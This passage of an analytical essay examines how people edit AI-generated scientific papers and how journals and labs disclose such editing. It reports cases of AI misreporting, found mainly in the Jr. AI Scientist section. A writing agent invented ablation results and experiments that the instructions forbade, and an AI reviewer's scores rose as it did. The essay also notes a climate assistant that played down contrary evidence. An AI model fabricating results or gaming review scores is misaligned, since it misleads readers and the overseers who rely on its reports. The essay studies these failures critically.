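They don't report how many statements they clarified. If ten of the 81 confirmed statements had needed clarifying, only 71 of the 102, or 70 percent, would have been both clear and correct as Kosmos wrote them. The clarifications may also have changed some claims. For instance, adding "in the cooled mice" to a statement that named no group narrows the claim as well as clarifying it.

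The instructions for interpretations were also generous. The scientists had to assume that the context was correct, so an interpretation could pass even if it followed from a wrong number. If an interpretation depends on one data-analysis statement, and mistakes in the two are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50 percent. But the scientists couldn't see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited, so they may have rejected some correct statements after choosing a different method.

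People can also correct a system through its instructions, which leaves no trace in the edited text. The objective for a study of solar cells included a warning that Kosmos "previously miscalculated fill factors", a measure of how well a cell delivers power. The software was to prefer the values in a summary table unless it could explain the discrepancy. Someone had evidently caught the mistake in earlier output and tried to prevent it from recurring.

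### An outside check in radiation biology

*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) tested hypotheses that Kosmos produced from three public datasets. It compared each result with a null model, which estimates what chance alone would produce. For a claim about a gene, this meant repeating the analysis with thousands of randomly chosen genes.

The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps control damaged cells. The second was that two genes, OGT and CDO1, would predict how strongly breast cancer cells turn other genes down or up after radiation. The third was that a 12-gene score would predict the return of prostate cancer after treatment. The table's last column gives constructed examples of wording that the results would support.

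| Kosmos's claim | Result | Random genes or gene sets that did at least as well | Supported wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-repair genes predict the p53 response | Correlation of −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% | Four cell lines are too few to tell whether DNA-repair genes predict the p53 response. |
| OGT predicts how far genes are turned down | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% | OGT does not stand out from other genes as a predictor. |
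| CDO1 predicts how far genes are turned up | Correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% | CDO1 activity is associated with the response in 16 breast cancer cell lines. |
| A 12-gene score predicts recurrence | Concordance of 0.613 in 248 patients | 1.66% on concordance, 37.4% on size of effect | The score has modest predictive value in these patients. |

A concordance of 0.613 means that in about 61 of 100 comparable pairs of patients, the cancer returned sooner in the patient with the higher score, compared with 50 expected from guessing.

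Nusrat and Nusrat call the CDO1 result well supported, the 12-gene score uncertain and the p53 hypothesis false. "False" is too strong for a hypothesis tested on four cell lines. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect correlation in either direction would arise by chance 2 times in 24, or about 8 percent of the time, which misses the usual 5 percent threshold. The test is therefore too small to support either the original "predicts" or an editor's change to "does not predict."

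About 39 of the 10,000 random genes predicted the response at least as well as CDO1. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching through thousands of genes, it could have named dozens of others with equally good results. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same data as Kosmos, so a chance pattern in that data would have appeared in their check too.

The paper itself could also use an edit, because the abstract says the 12-gene score "does not capture a prognostic signal", but the results section says it has "genuine signal".

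### Mistakes in unedited papers

A careful editor of an AI-written paper needs more than the paper. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, describe a system that starts from an existing machine-learning paper and its code, and tries to improve on the method. It wrote 18 papers, six for each of three starting papers. The developers chose one from each set and compared the unedited text with the code and results. They found no citations of non-existent works and no methods that had improperly used test data, but they did find four other kinds of mistake:

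- Some citations were irrelevant to the sentences they were supposed to support. The system had read only the abstracts of newly added references.
- Some descriptions of methods were unclear or misleading. One paper described a step that existed in the code as an option, but that the experiments never used.
- Some papers reported findings that were not visible in their figures.
- Some papers described additional experiments that never took place, although the instructions prohibited this.

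An editor could catch the first and third kinds by reading the cited papers and looking at the figures, but would need the code to catch the second and the results files to catch the fourth. Miyai and colleagues note that the invented experiments tended to appear in secondary analyses, where even a human reviewer might miss them.

Asking the system to revise its own paper could make the paper worse. When an AI reviewer requested more thorough ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, the writing agent often made them up, and the review score rose. Miyai and colleagues then prohibited invented results and gave the agent detailed, well-structured summaries of the real ones. The summaries were particularly important, but the agent still invented some results.

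Review scores were also a poor guide to which papers needed the least correction. For one starting paper, the developers chose a version that scored 6 over others that scored 6.25 and 6.5, because the higher-scoring ones contained more made-up numbers and claims.

Editing the text cannot fix some mistakes. One starting paper concerned software that separates images of familiar categories from images of unfamiliar ones. The AI system tried to improve the software by adjusting scores within each batch of images. But the test code put only familiar or only unfamiliar images in each batch, so the adjustment depended on the correct answer and produced false gains. A paper could report those gains accurately and still be wrong. Miyai and colleagues say that human experts would spot the problem immediately, and Miyai had co-written the starting paper. A copy-editor without that background would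 probably have improved the wording and kept the false result.

### From a generated draft to a conference paper

Lange and colleagues report both how many words they changed in the paper they produced with The Agentic Scientist and what they checked. Before submission, they confirmed that the code tested the stated hypotheses and that the tables and figures matched the code's output. They also checked that every cited work existed and supported the sentence that cited it, and removed several citations that failed.

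| Stage | Words inserted | Words deleted | Changes they describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before submission | 664 (17.5%) | 405 (10.7%) | Corrected overstated claims, added statistical analyses, fixed references, improved the writing |
| After peer review | 1,329 (32.8%) | 630 (15.6%) | Explained the method more clearly, qualified claims about earlier work, added results |

The most consequential known edit came in the first stage. After adding statistical analyses, the researchers changed "significantly exceeds" to "performs on par with" in the comparison of ED-PPO with the standard BP-PPO. These six words are about half a percent of the words they changed before submission.

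The second stage involved twice as many inserted words, mostly for a different purpose. The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject, and two of them asked for clearer explanations of the method. Such explanations add words even when they don't change any claims.

Some later edits did affect claims. Error Diffusion trains a network without backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients, which indicate how to adjust each connection. The submitted version's wording about gradients could mislead readers about this. The researchers changed it to "proxy" or "local surrogate" gradients, so the final version no longer implies that the method calculates actual gradients.

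### Editors who know that a machine wrote the text

Lange and colleagues knew where their draft came from and had reason to be suspicious. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing the source of a text changes how people edit it. In a randomised trial, 297 people with a background in computer science each edited three abstracts. Some received the original abstracts of published papers, while others received versions that GPT-4o had written from excerpts of the same papers. In each group, the researchers told only some editors who or what had written the text.

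Three reviewers then compared each edited abstract with the published original and voted on whether the edited version did justice to the research. An editor could earn a $15 bonus if at least two reviewers accepted an abstract picked at random from the editor's three. Hazra and colleagues measured the amount of editing by counting the single-character changes needed to turn the unedited abstract into the edited one.

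| Source of the abstract | Editor knew the source | Average number of character changes | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 210 | 77.3% |

Editors changed abstracts less when they knew whether a human or an AI had written them. The drop was statistically significant for human abstracts but not for AI abstracts (p = 0.176). Yet Hazra and colleagues write in their conclusion that AI-generated abstracts "received more extensive edits when attribution was disclosed", which is the opposite direction from their results.

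Abstracts with more edits were more likely to be accepted overall, but the group that edited least had the highest acceptance rate. The rise from 70.6 to 77.3 percent could be due to chance (p = 0.081). If it is real, the editors who knew the text was AI-generated must have made better changes, since they didn't make more.

Among editors who didn't know the source, those with doctorates changed AI abstracts more than human ones, while the others changed human abstracts more. The editors with doctorates may have noticed weaknesses that less experienced editors took for good writing.

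The trial is weak evidence about correcting mistakes, though. The researchers had checked the excerpts for accuracy and planted no errors in the abstracts, so there may have been few to find. The reviewers judged each abstract as a whole and didn't check its claims one by one.

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used 869 keystroke records from the same trial to study how the editors worked. They grouped the keystrokes into short bursts and sorted the bursts by whether they added, cut, replaced or restructured text. Among editors with at least a master's degree, knowing that an abstract was AI-written lowered the share of restructuring by 16.1 percentage points and raised the share of replacement by 18.8 points. For human abstracts, knowing the source had roughly the opposite effect.

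Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text. Whatever the cause, the habit would matter for research reports, because replacing a few words can correct "significantly exceeds" but can't fix a report that leads with the wrong finding or bases an argument on an experiment that never happened.

Editing also did little to remove the stylistic differences between the two kinds of abstract. Both before and after editing, AI abstracts had clearer subjects and verbs but weaker links between sentences. The weakest passages tended to improve and the strongest to get worse. That may partly be regression to the mean, since a passage with an extreme score will tend to move toward the average after almost any change. The scores also measure only style, so an edit that made a true claim false could raise them.

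### A climate report by 13 scientists

Sometimes no experiment or calculation can settle whether an edit is right. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, in which 13 climate scientists worked with an assistant based on Google's Gemini models to assess whether the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries heat through the Atlantic, is becoming unstable. The assistant drafted an outline and then a report, and the scientists revised both, producing 104 versions in about 46 hours of logged working time.

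Buck and colleagues matched sentences in the assistant's draft of the report with sentences in the final version, and calculated two measures:

retention = draft sentences with a match / all draft sentences = 123 / 131 = 93.9 percent

intervention = final sentences without a match / all final sentences = 168 / 288 = 58.3 percent

A reader could infer from the first number that the scientists accepted nearly everything, and from the second that they wrote most of the report themselves. A reader can't tell from either number which claims changed, because two sentences count as a match if they express the same theme.

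One matched pair concerns early warning signals, statistical patterns that may appear before a sudden shift in the climate. The draft's recommendation was to "refine the theoretical application" of these signals. The final version's was to "move beyond purely statistical" signals and develop indicators based on physics. The pair counts as retained, although the advice changed from improving an approach to going beyond it.

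Buck and colleagues single out two corrections as the most consequential. The scientists contradicted the draft's claim of "full scientific consensus" that the circulation is weakening, and they lowered the confidence that human activity is responsible from "Medium" to "Low". The second change replaces one word and keeps the theme, so the sentence would count as retained under the paper's definition. The scientists also added evidence that the draft had missed, including measurements suggesting that the circulation has been more stable than previously thought, a disagreement the assistant had played down.

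The measures don't cleanly separate human from machine writing either. Buck and colleagues treat the unmatched sentences as new human work, but the assistant generated about 80 percent of the revisions, often in response to the scientists' comments. Some of the "human" sentences therefore probably express a scientist's ideas in the assistant's words.

This was a single project without a comparison group, and the scientists who made the corrections also co-authored the paper. Their judgement is the only standard for whether "Low" is more accurate than "Medium". They may also have missed some problems because they started from the assistant's text. In a later survey, 31 percent agreed that the draft had anchored their thinking, 23 percent disagreed and the rest were neutral.

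### Comparing claims instead of words

Word counts, character changes and matched sentences all measure how much of a text an edit left unchanged. To find out whether the edit corrected the report, someone has to compare the two versions claim by claim and check both against the evidence. The table shows this comparison for the edit to the Agentic Scientist paper.

| Part of the claim | Before: "significantly exceeds" | After: "performs on par with" | Evidence needed |
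|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | ED-PPO scores higher than BP-PPO | The two score about the same | Scores from repeated runs of both methods |
| Certainty | A statistical test favours ED-PPO | No test favours either method | The added statistical analyses |
| Population | No tasks named | No tasks named | Results for each task |
| Relation, novelty and credit | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | None |

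The edit in the third row may have left a problem in place. Lange and colleagues report that ED-PPO was comparable to standard methods on several simulated robot tasks, but less consistent with a humanoid robot and in a game called Craftax. "On par" is still too broad unless the surrounding text names the tasks. It may also be too certain, because failing to find a difference between two methods is weaker evidence than showing that they are equally good.

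For a whole report, the comparison takes four steps:

1. List the claims in both versions, including any that appear in only one.
2. Pair the claims that address the same point, even if the wording is different.
3. Compare the parts of each pair and note what changed.
4. Check both versions of each changed claim against the code, data or cited source.

The fourth step is to separate corrections from new mistakes. People introduce mistakes too, as the research on spin in medical papers found. Suppose a narrative has 25 claims and five are wrong. An editor who corrects three and makes a correct one wrong leaves three wrong claims. Another editor might change the same number of words and leave all five mistakes.

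Neither Lange and colleagues nor Buck and colleagues report such a tally. Mitchener and colleagues already have instructions for judging individual statements. They could have scientists apply these to a report before and after editing, without telling them which version is which. They would have to record unclear statements as unclear instead of repairing them first. A Kosmos run produces three or four narratives, so a full comparison would cover about 75 to 100 claims in each version.

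## What journals and conferences require authors to disclose

Readers can compare a raw report with its edited version only if they know both exist, and journals could require authors to disclose this. Manusights' *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026) covers 49 AI policies from publishers, societies and journals, checked in October 2026. Of these, 44 require authors to disclose AI use, and another three request disclosure only of AI used in the research itself. None of the 49 allows an AI system to be listed as an author.

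Most of these policies were written for people who use software to help with their own papers, but in a curated report, the software writes the paper and people edit it.

### The rules in late 2026

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section on AI to its recommendations for medical journals in January (ICMJE, 2026). ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells authors to name the tool they used and what they used it for. Under its *Use of AI by Authors*, failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

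Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, sorts AI uses into three colours in its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*. Green uses, such as polishing language, don't influence scholarly judgement. Amber uses may affect interpretation, framing or emphasis, so they need human oversight and disclosure. Red uses, such as presenting AI-generated conclusions as a person's own, are forbidden.

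The Science journals lifted a ban on AI-generated text in November 2023, as Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* reports. In return, they asked authors to disclose details, including the full prompt.

PLOS, an open-access publisher, has just revised its rules, and PLOS Medicine (2026) outlined the update on 2 December. The PLOS details in the table may be out of date because they reflect the rules as of April 2026, which Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines* summarises.

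Heaton (2026) explains in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* that Oxford University Press revised its guidelines in September. Kairos' *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements* quotes an older version of the publisher's rule, which specified where the disclosure should go.

| Publisher or body | What authors declare | Where | Language polishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | The tool, its purpose and how they used it | Cover letter and paper | No stated exemption |
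| Springer Nature | Use in the research and the manuscript, with tool versions, dates, prompts and the extent of AI's contribution | Methods, and an "AI Use Declaration" at the end | Should be declared |
| Science (rule of November 2023) | Use in the study, the writing or the presentation, with the full prompt | Cover letter, acknowledgements and methods | No stated exemption |
| PLOS (rule of April 2026) | The tools, how authors validated the output, and which parts AI affected | Methods, or acknowledgements if there are no methods | No stated exemption |
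| Oxford University Press | "Any significant use" | Methods or acknowledgements, and cover letter (older rule) | Depends on what counts as significant |

Large machine-learning conferences also use checklists. The organisers of Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for AI-written papers, adapted theirs from the one used by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors state on it whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. This covers claims made inaccurate by a bad edit, whoever made it, but authors are assessing their own papers.

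### The polishing exemption

Publishers disagree about whether authors must declare AI help with language, and Springer Nature seems to have changed its policy. An earlier version of its guidance, *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, said that AI-assisted copy editing "does not need to be declared". The current version says it should be declared, although the entry for green uses recommends disclosure without clearly requiring it. SAGE exempts assistive AI from disclosure, according to an overview by Nair.

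A proposed worldwide standard would generally keep an exemption for spellchecking, grammar correction, polishing and formatting that don't affect the meaning. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026) put the draft, *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research*, out for consultation from July to October, with support from the International Science Council and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). Authors would disclose any AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. They would ask whether a colleague in the field would reasonably need to know about the use to understand or assess the work. Many small uses could together require disclosure.

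The exemption works only if authors notice when a rewrite has changed their meaning. In Yang and Wang's experiment, about 30 percent of the checkable rewrites failed to preserve meaning despite instructions to do so. An author who mistook such a rewrite for polishing would, in good faith, not disclose it.

The exemption also applies to software that polishes a person's text. None of the five rules in the table explicitly requires people to report their edits to AI-generated text, so none sets a similar threshold for polishing it.

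### Rules about checking, and rules about reporting changes

ICMJE tells authors to "carefully review and edit" AI-generated content because it can be incorrect, incomplete or biased, but it doesn't tell them to report what they changed. A disclosure therefore may not show whether an author's edits corrected errors or introduced them. Oxford University Press also makes authors responsible for reviewing and verifying AI-generated content, and Heaton mentions no requirement to list the corrections.

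The April rule at PLOS came closer to requiring authors to disclose their corrections, because they had to explain how they validated the AI output. An author who had found mistakes would probably mention them, but could also comply by describing the checks without saying what changed as a result.

Springer Nature requires human judgement to be "demonstrable" for amber uses but doesn't specify what would demonstrate it. It is less strict about the key points and plain-language summaries that some of its journals draft with in-house AI tools. An author or editor always edits and checks these, but the publisher calls them "accessory content" and promises a declaration only for more substantive uses. Since many people read only the summary, a mistake there could mislead more readers than one in the methods.

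The requirement to provide prompts may reveal the most about human editing, although that was probably not its purpose. For a regenerated report, publishing the full prompt would show readers the human-written titles and summaries in it, but not the titles they replaced.

In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) criticizes journals for asking whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. He proposes that researchers keep a short record of AI's influence on their decisions as they work. For a curated report, the record would also have to cover people's decisions about the AI's text.

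### What the rules would have required for the Kosmos report

The table shows how each rule, read literally, would apply if the researchers had submitted the consolidated Kosmos report on Alzheimer's neurons to a journal as an article. They based that report on the iteration 8 report and added their own titles and summaries.

| Rule | What the researchers would have had to disclose | What they could have left out |
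|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | That Kosmos analysed the data and wrote the text, and for what purpose | The choice of iteration 8 and the rewriting |
| Springer Nature | The same, plus the prompts and the extent of AI's contribution | The original titles and the reason for choosing iteration 8 |
| Science (2023) | The same, plus the full prompt | The original titles and the reason for choosing iteration 8 |
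| PLOS (April 2026) | Kosmos's role, the parts it affected and how the researchers validated them | The choice and the rewriting, unless they counted as validation |
| Oxford University Press | That they had made significant use of Kosmos | The choice and the rewriting |

PLOS required authors to list the parts that AI affected. Kosmos generated the whole final report, so that list would have included every part of it, and readers could not have identified the human wording by elimination.

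Springer Nature might have rejected the article anyway, because its guidance says authors should not use AI to write entire manuscripts or interpret data. The researchers would then have had a reason to emphasise their curation as evidence of human judgement.

The Kosmos paper describes the curation in its methods section, which is more disclosure than ICMJE, the April PLOS rule or Oxford University Press would have required. It doesn't include the prompt for the final report, which the Science and Springer Nature rules would cover.

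### Agents4Science 2025

One conference, Agents4Science, asked about both the human and the AI contributions to each paper. It was held online on 22 October 2025 and required every paper to have an AI system as first author. In the announcement, *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), the organisers argued that existing norms give researchers an incentive to "hide or minimize AI's contributions".

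People could offer ideas, check output and give feedback, but the AI had to write the code, make the figures and write the text. The rules on the Agents4Science website also asked human co-authors to document their contributions clearly. The Kosmos curation would have been a borderline case under those rules, because writing a replacement summary was the AI's job, but giving it to the system as material for a new report looks more like feedback.

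*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the form that every submission had to include. Authors graded four stages of the work: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing.

| Grade | Share of the contribution |
|---|---|
| A | At least 95 percent human |
| B | 50 to 95 percent human |
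| C | 50 to 95 percent AI |
| D | At least 95 percent AI |

Authors also explained each grade in a few sentences. The conference website shows the grades and a total AI score out of 12, as described in Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions*.

The conference received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. Three language models reviewed the other 253, human experts assessed the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48. People tended to contribute more to hypotheses and experimental design than to analysis and writing.

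| Reported AI involvement | All submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Grade D in all four stages | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Grade C or D in all four stages | 56.7% | 55.3% |

Bianchi and colleagues take the drop in the first row as a sign that better papers tended to involve more human work, but the evidence is weak. The percentages are consistent with 7 of 47 accepted papers and 59 of 253 submissions, and a gap that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The second row hardly changes. Authors also estimated their own papers' grades, and those who want to show off an AI system have a reason to overstate its contribution.

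### Percentages and explanations

The grades measure how much people contributed, not how much their contribution mattered. If a person writes a new 100-word summary for a 3,000-word report, the human share of the text is about 3 percent, so the writing stage would still get a D even if the summary changed the main finding.

The written explanations could fill this gap. The completed copy in *LECTOR* (2025) shows that the form defines writing to include figures, layout and the "formulation of narrative". That last phrase covers the Kosmos researchers' preference for a more cohesive story, so an honest answer would have mentioned it. This form fits the Kosmos curation better than any other rule or form that publishers and conferences had in place.

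In practice, authors could keep the explanations vague. *LECTOR*, a paper about software that schedules vocabulary practice, has a C for its hypothesis and a D for everything else. People handled formatting problems and "specific tasks that AI could not complete after multiple iterations". The form doesn't list those tasks, so readers can't tell whether they affected any claims.

Another completed form, in *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025), reports no manual writing but describes a person who approved or rejected the AI's ideas. That person may have influenced the paper's message more than a copy-editor who changed hundreds of words.

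*LECTOR* also shows that a statement of human review guarantees little. According to the form, people reviewed and verified the data analysis. Yet the paper still calls a gain of 1.8 percentage points "statistically significant". That claim needed editing, because the authors answer "No" in the accompanying checklist to the question about error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests.

References had similar problems across the conference. An automated check flagged at least one suspect reference in about 56 percent of the submissions. Bianchi and colleagues still recommend that journals adopt a similar form, which would at least give readers a place to look for human edits.

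### Newer venues and forms

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a later experiment meant to exclude all human editing. Over twelve weeks, 936 AI agents from 35 laboratories posted studies to a preprint server. Their human operators provided hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code, debug or edit papers. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from.

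If the operators followed the rule, readers get the raw text and need no statement about edits. The ledger can't prove that they followed it, because a person can change a claim without changing its numbers. The text was also not always a first draft, since 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publishing.

For ordinary research that uses AI agents, the most relevant form is a voluntary checklist from November 2026. Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026), in *ACORN*, designed it to comply with the policies of seven publishers, including Springer Nature and the publisher of *Science*. It has 17 core items and five optional ones. One section covers where and why people agreed or disagreed with the agent's decisions, and another how far they verified its output.

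ACORN would probably have recorded the researchers' central choice in the Kosmos curation, which was to use the system's earlier report instead of its later one. But the agent drafts the checklist from the project's conversation history, so if someone rewrote a title in a word processor, they would have to remember to add that change themselves.

Even detailed disclosures can leave out what human editing changed. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), a contributor named Mohseni states that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafted feedback and proposed passages from arguments that Mohseni supplied. Mohseni reviewed and edited the drafts and decided which suggestions to send. The statement, which Claude also drafted and Mohseni edited, makes clear whose arguments they were but doesn't describe the edits.

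The draft global standard may eventually call for more disclosure. Weaver and colleagues asked respondents how desirable it would be for authors to report what people had "reviewed, verified, or corrected". One of their sample statements names an author who revised AI-generated survey questions to remove biased wording. A similar statement for the Kosmos report could name the person who replaced each title and explain why.

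### Accountability and the reader's interest

The usual defence of the current rules is that human authors are responsible for every claim, however it was produced. Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, writes that AI assistance does not transfer this responsibility. On this view, readers need to know that the authors stand behind the published claim, but not how they drafted it. Journals don't normally ask human authors who changed the title in the third draft. If the title is wrong, the authors must correct it, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

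Documentation also takes time. Some participants in the consultation on the global standard thought describing human checks would be excessive. An author who had to explain every changed word might reasonably decide to publish the unedited text with its mistakes.

But readers can't judge how much weight to give a claim just from knowing who is responsible for it. Suppose a system concludes from its analyses that matrix loss follows tau accumulation, and a specialist who examines the same evidence agrees. The report then contains two judgements, though they are not fully independent. If the specialist wrote the conclusion and the system repeated it, readers may count one person's opinion twice. The authors are equally accountable in both cases.

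Leung wants disclosures to specify what a tool did and who verified the results, so that reviewers can concentrate on the science. The editors of a psychiatry journal go further in *On the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Publishing* (Goldberg, Freeman and colleagues, 2026), arguing that acknowledging AI use does not by itself settle concerns about scientific integrity. *Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading the human contribution separately from the quality of the knowledge, so that researchers would not have to exaggerate their part in a paper for it to be judged sound.

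How much readers need to know about human editing depends on what the paper claims. For a paper about proteins, it may be enough that the authors are accountable and the evidence has been checked well. But when a paper is about what an AI system can do by itself, human edits are part of the experiment, so authors would have to report them even if the journal had no AI policy. The Kosmos paper makes both kinds of claim, so its curation belongs in the methods section, where the researchers put it.

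### Compliance and the fear of a penalty

Few authors disclose AI use. Two research letters in *JAMA* found disclosures in about 3.3 percent of manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network journals and 5.7 percent of those submitted to BMJ journals. About 14 percent of biomedical abstracts from 2024 contained signs of AI-generated wording, according to an analysis reported by *Nature*. The samples differ, and such signs can mislead, but underreporting probably explains much of the gap.

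Confusion is one cause. In the Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 74 percent were unclear about what AI use they should disclose, and one respondent admitted to making AI use "undetectable" because of this uncertainty. Only 36 percent kept records of their AI use. If a journal began asking about human edits, many authors would therefore have to reconstruct them from memory.

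A missing statement is also ambiguous. Weaver and colleagues point out that it can mean that the authors used no AI, used it only in minor ways, hid substantive use or never considered the question. They suggest that journals could require an explicit statement even when there is nothing to report. The same requirement would work for human edits. Without a statement, readers can't tell whether a report is unedited or heavily rewritten. A truthful line such as "Nobody changed the generated text" would resolve the ambiguity.

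Many authors also expect disclosure to count against them. In the Oxford survey, 44 percent worried that it would make others think less of their work. A RheumNow article on JAMA's updated guidance likewise reports that some authors avoid disclosure because they fear biased editorial review. These fears don't show how often editors actually penalise authors for disclosing. Researchers could measure that by randomly assigning editors to receive the same manuscript with or without a disclosure.

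Every paper at Agents4Science disclosed AI involvement, so the conference's results can't show whether disclosure affects acceptance. Fully AI-driven work made up a smaller share of accepted papers than of submissions, but this could reflect the quality of the work, the reactions of reviewers who saw the disclosed level of AI involvement, or chance.

According to Nair, COPE added undisclosed AI involvement to its grounds for retraction in August 2025. These policies include no comparable penalty for hiding human involvement, although developers of autonomous research systems have a motive to hide it. A paper looks like weaker evidence of an AI's ability once readers learn that a person wrote its main conclusion.

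## What laboratories disclose, and records that let readers check

Journals rarely ask how people edited a machine-written text, so readers depend on what laboratories choose to disclose. Some publish transcripts of a whole project, while others announce a result in a single social media post.

### Statements about human input

Edison Scientific discloses the Kosmos curation in a short methods note, but readers can check the edits to plots more easily than the edits to titles. In the main figures of the paper by Mitchener and colleagues, blue sections show Kosmos's own plots and orange sections show checks made by people. The captions link to the notebooks that produced Kosmos's plots, so a reader who doubts that the developers edited the plots only for legibility can compare a published plot with the original. The paper has no similar links from the new titles to the old ones.

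Sakana AI submitted its workshop papers unedited and links to generated papers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also watermarks its papers to mark them as AI-generated, though a watermark doesn't show later edits or how many other papers the system wrote. People edited the conference paper produced with The Agentic Scientist, and Lange and colleagues published counts of the inserted and deleted words. They took the counts from latexdiff, a program that marks every insertion and deletion between two versions of a document. Readers would learn more from the marked document than from the counts, because they could see which claims had changed.

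The company Intology announced that its system Zochi was the first AI to "independently pass peer review" at a top-ranked conference. According to Intology, people supplied the general research area, made the figures, formatted the citations and fixed minor errors. They also checked all the results and code, and wrote the reply to the reviewers without the system's help.

Of these, the reply matters most to whether "independently" is accurate, because authors use it to answer objections before the final decision. People had therefore defended the machine's paper before the conference accepted it. Intology discloses this, but near the end of a long announcement. The company also judged for itself that the fixes were "minor", and the announcement doesn't include the draft, so readers can't tell whether any of the fixes changed a claim.

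### Releases of mathematical results

The most detailed disclosure among these examples is a post that Anthropic published in August 2026. An employee who is not a mathematician had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved claim that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Claude did not prove it, but it showed that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6 percent.

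The post describes two sessions. In the first, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. In the second, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, while the employee mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Anthropic published detailed transcripts, Claude's paper, a computer-checkable proof and a shorter explanation by its own mathematicians. Readers can therefore learn that the result was a by-product of a failed attempt at a larger problem.

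Even this disclosure is incomplete. Anthropic later replaced the paper with a version that Claude had revised "to provide a clearer proof and additional historical context", but the post's changelog doesn't list the changed passages. A clearer proof may not change any claims, but added history can change how new a result appears, and this result draws heavily on earlier work by several mathematicians.

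Anthropic credits an internal Claude model for a paper, released in December, on the invariant subspace problem, a question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. It states that researchers read and confirmed the work and improved its presentation. Improving the presentation could mean anything from correcting typos to rewriting the introduction. However, the release includes a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, which limits the harm an edit can do.

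*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how outside auditors rebuilt the proof and ran it through three separate checking programs. They also confirmed that the formal statement concerns a Hilbert space, which has well-defined lengths and angles, and not merely the more general Banach space. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, so a title that named the wrong kind of space would have described an old result.

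OpenAI's October paper on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, went through a more thorough rewrite. The paper refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the problem's size, and OpenAI checked the refutation in Lean. The Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) describes the preparation. OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the checking and release, and he recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. OpenAI did not pay them or require them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release.

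Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that the manuscript and the Lean proof are public. Specialists can use them to check the theorem, but not to tell how much the rewrite changed the explanation around it.

A very short announcement can be enough to let readers check a result. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used 216 characters to announce a counterexample, found with Claude, to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain kind of formula must be reversible. A specialist can check the counterexample, an explicit formula, without knowing how it was found. But readers would need a much longer account to learn how many attempts failed first or how much the mathematician contributed.

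The table compares the main examples.

| Work | What people did to the text | Raw output | Attempts | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos's Alzheimer's report, Edison Scientific | Chose a report, wrote new titles and summaries | Notebooks, but no separate links to the two earlier reports | One run of 35 iterations described | Described but not shown |
| Workshop papers, Sakana AI | Nothing | Published | Three submissions, total number of manuscripts not given | None needed |
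| Agentic Scientist conference paper, Sakana AI | Corrected claims, references and wording | Edited version reprinted | One submission | Word counts and examples |
| Zochi's conference paper, Intology | Made figures, formatted citations, fixed minor errors | Not in the announcement | One submission | General description |
| Zeta function paper, Anthropic | No human edits described | Paper and transcripts | Two sessions, with 650 failed ideas in the first | Reasons for the revision, but no list of changes |
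| Invariant subspace paper, Anthropic | Improved the presentation | Paper and formal proof | None reported | General description |
| 3-SAT paper, OpenAI | Prepared a more readable version | Paper and formal proof, unclear for the first version | None reported | Reason for the rewrite |

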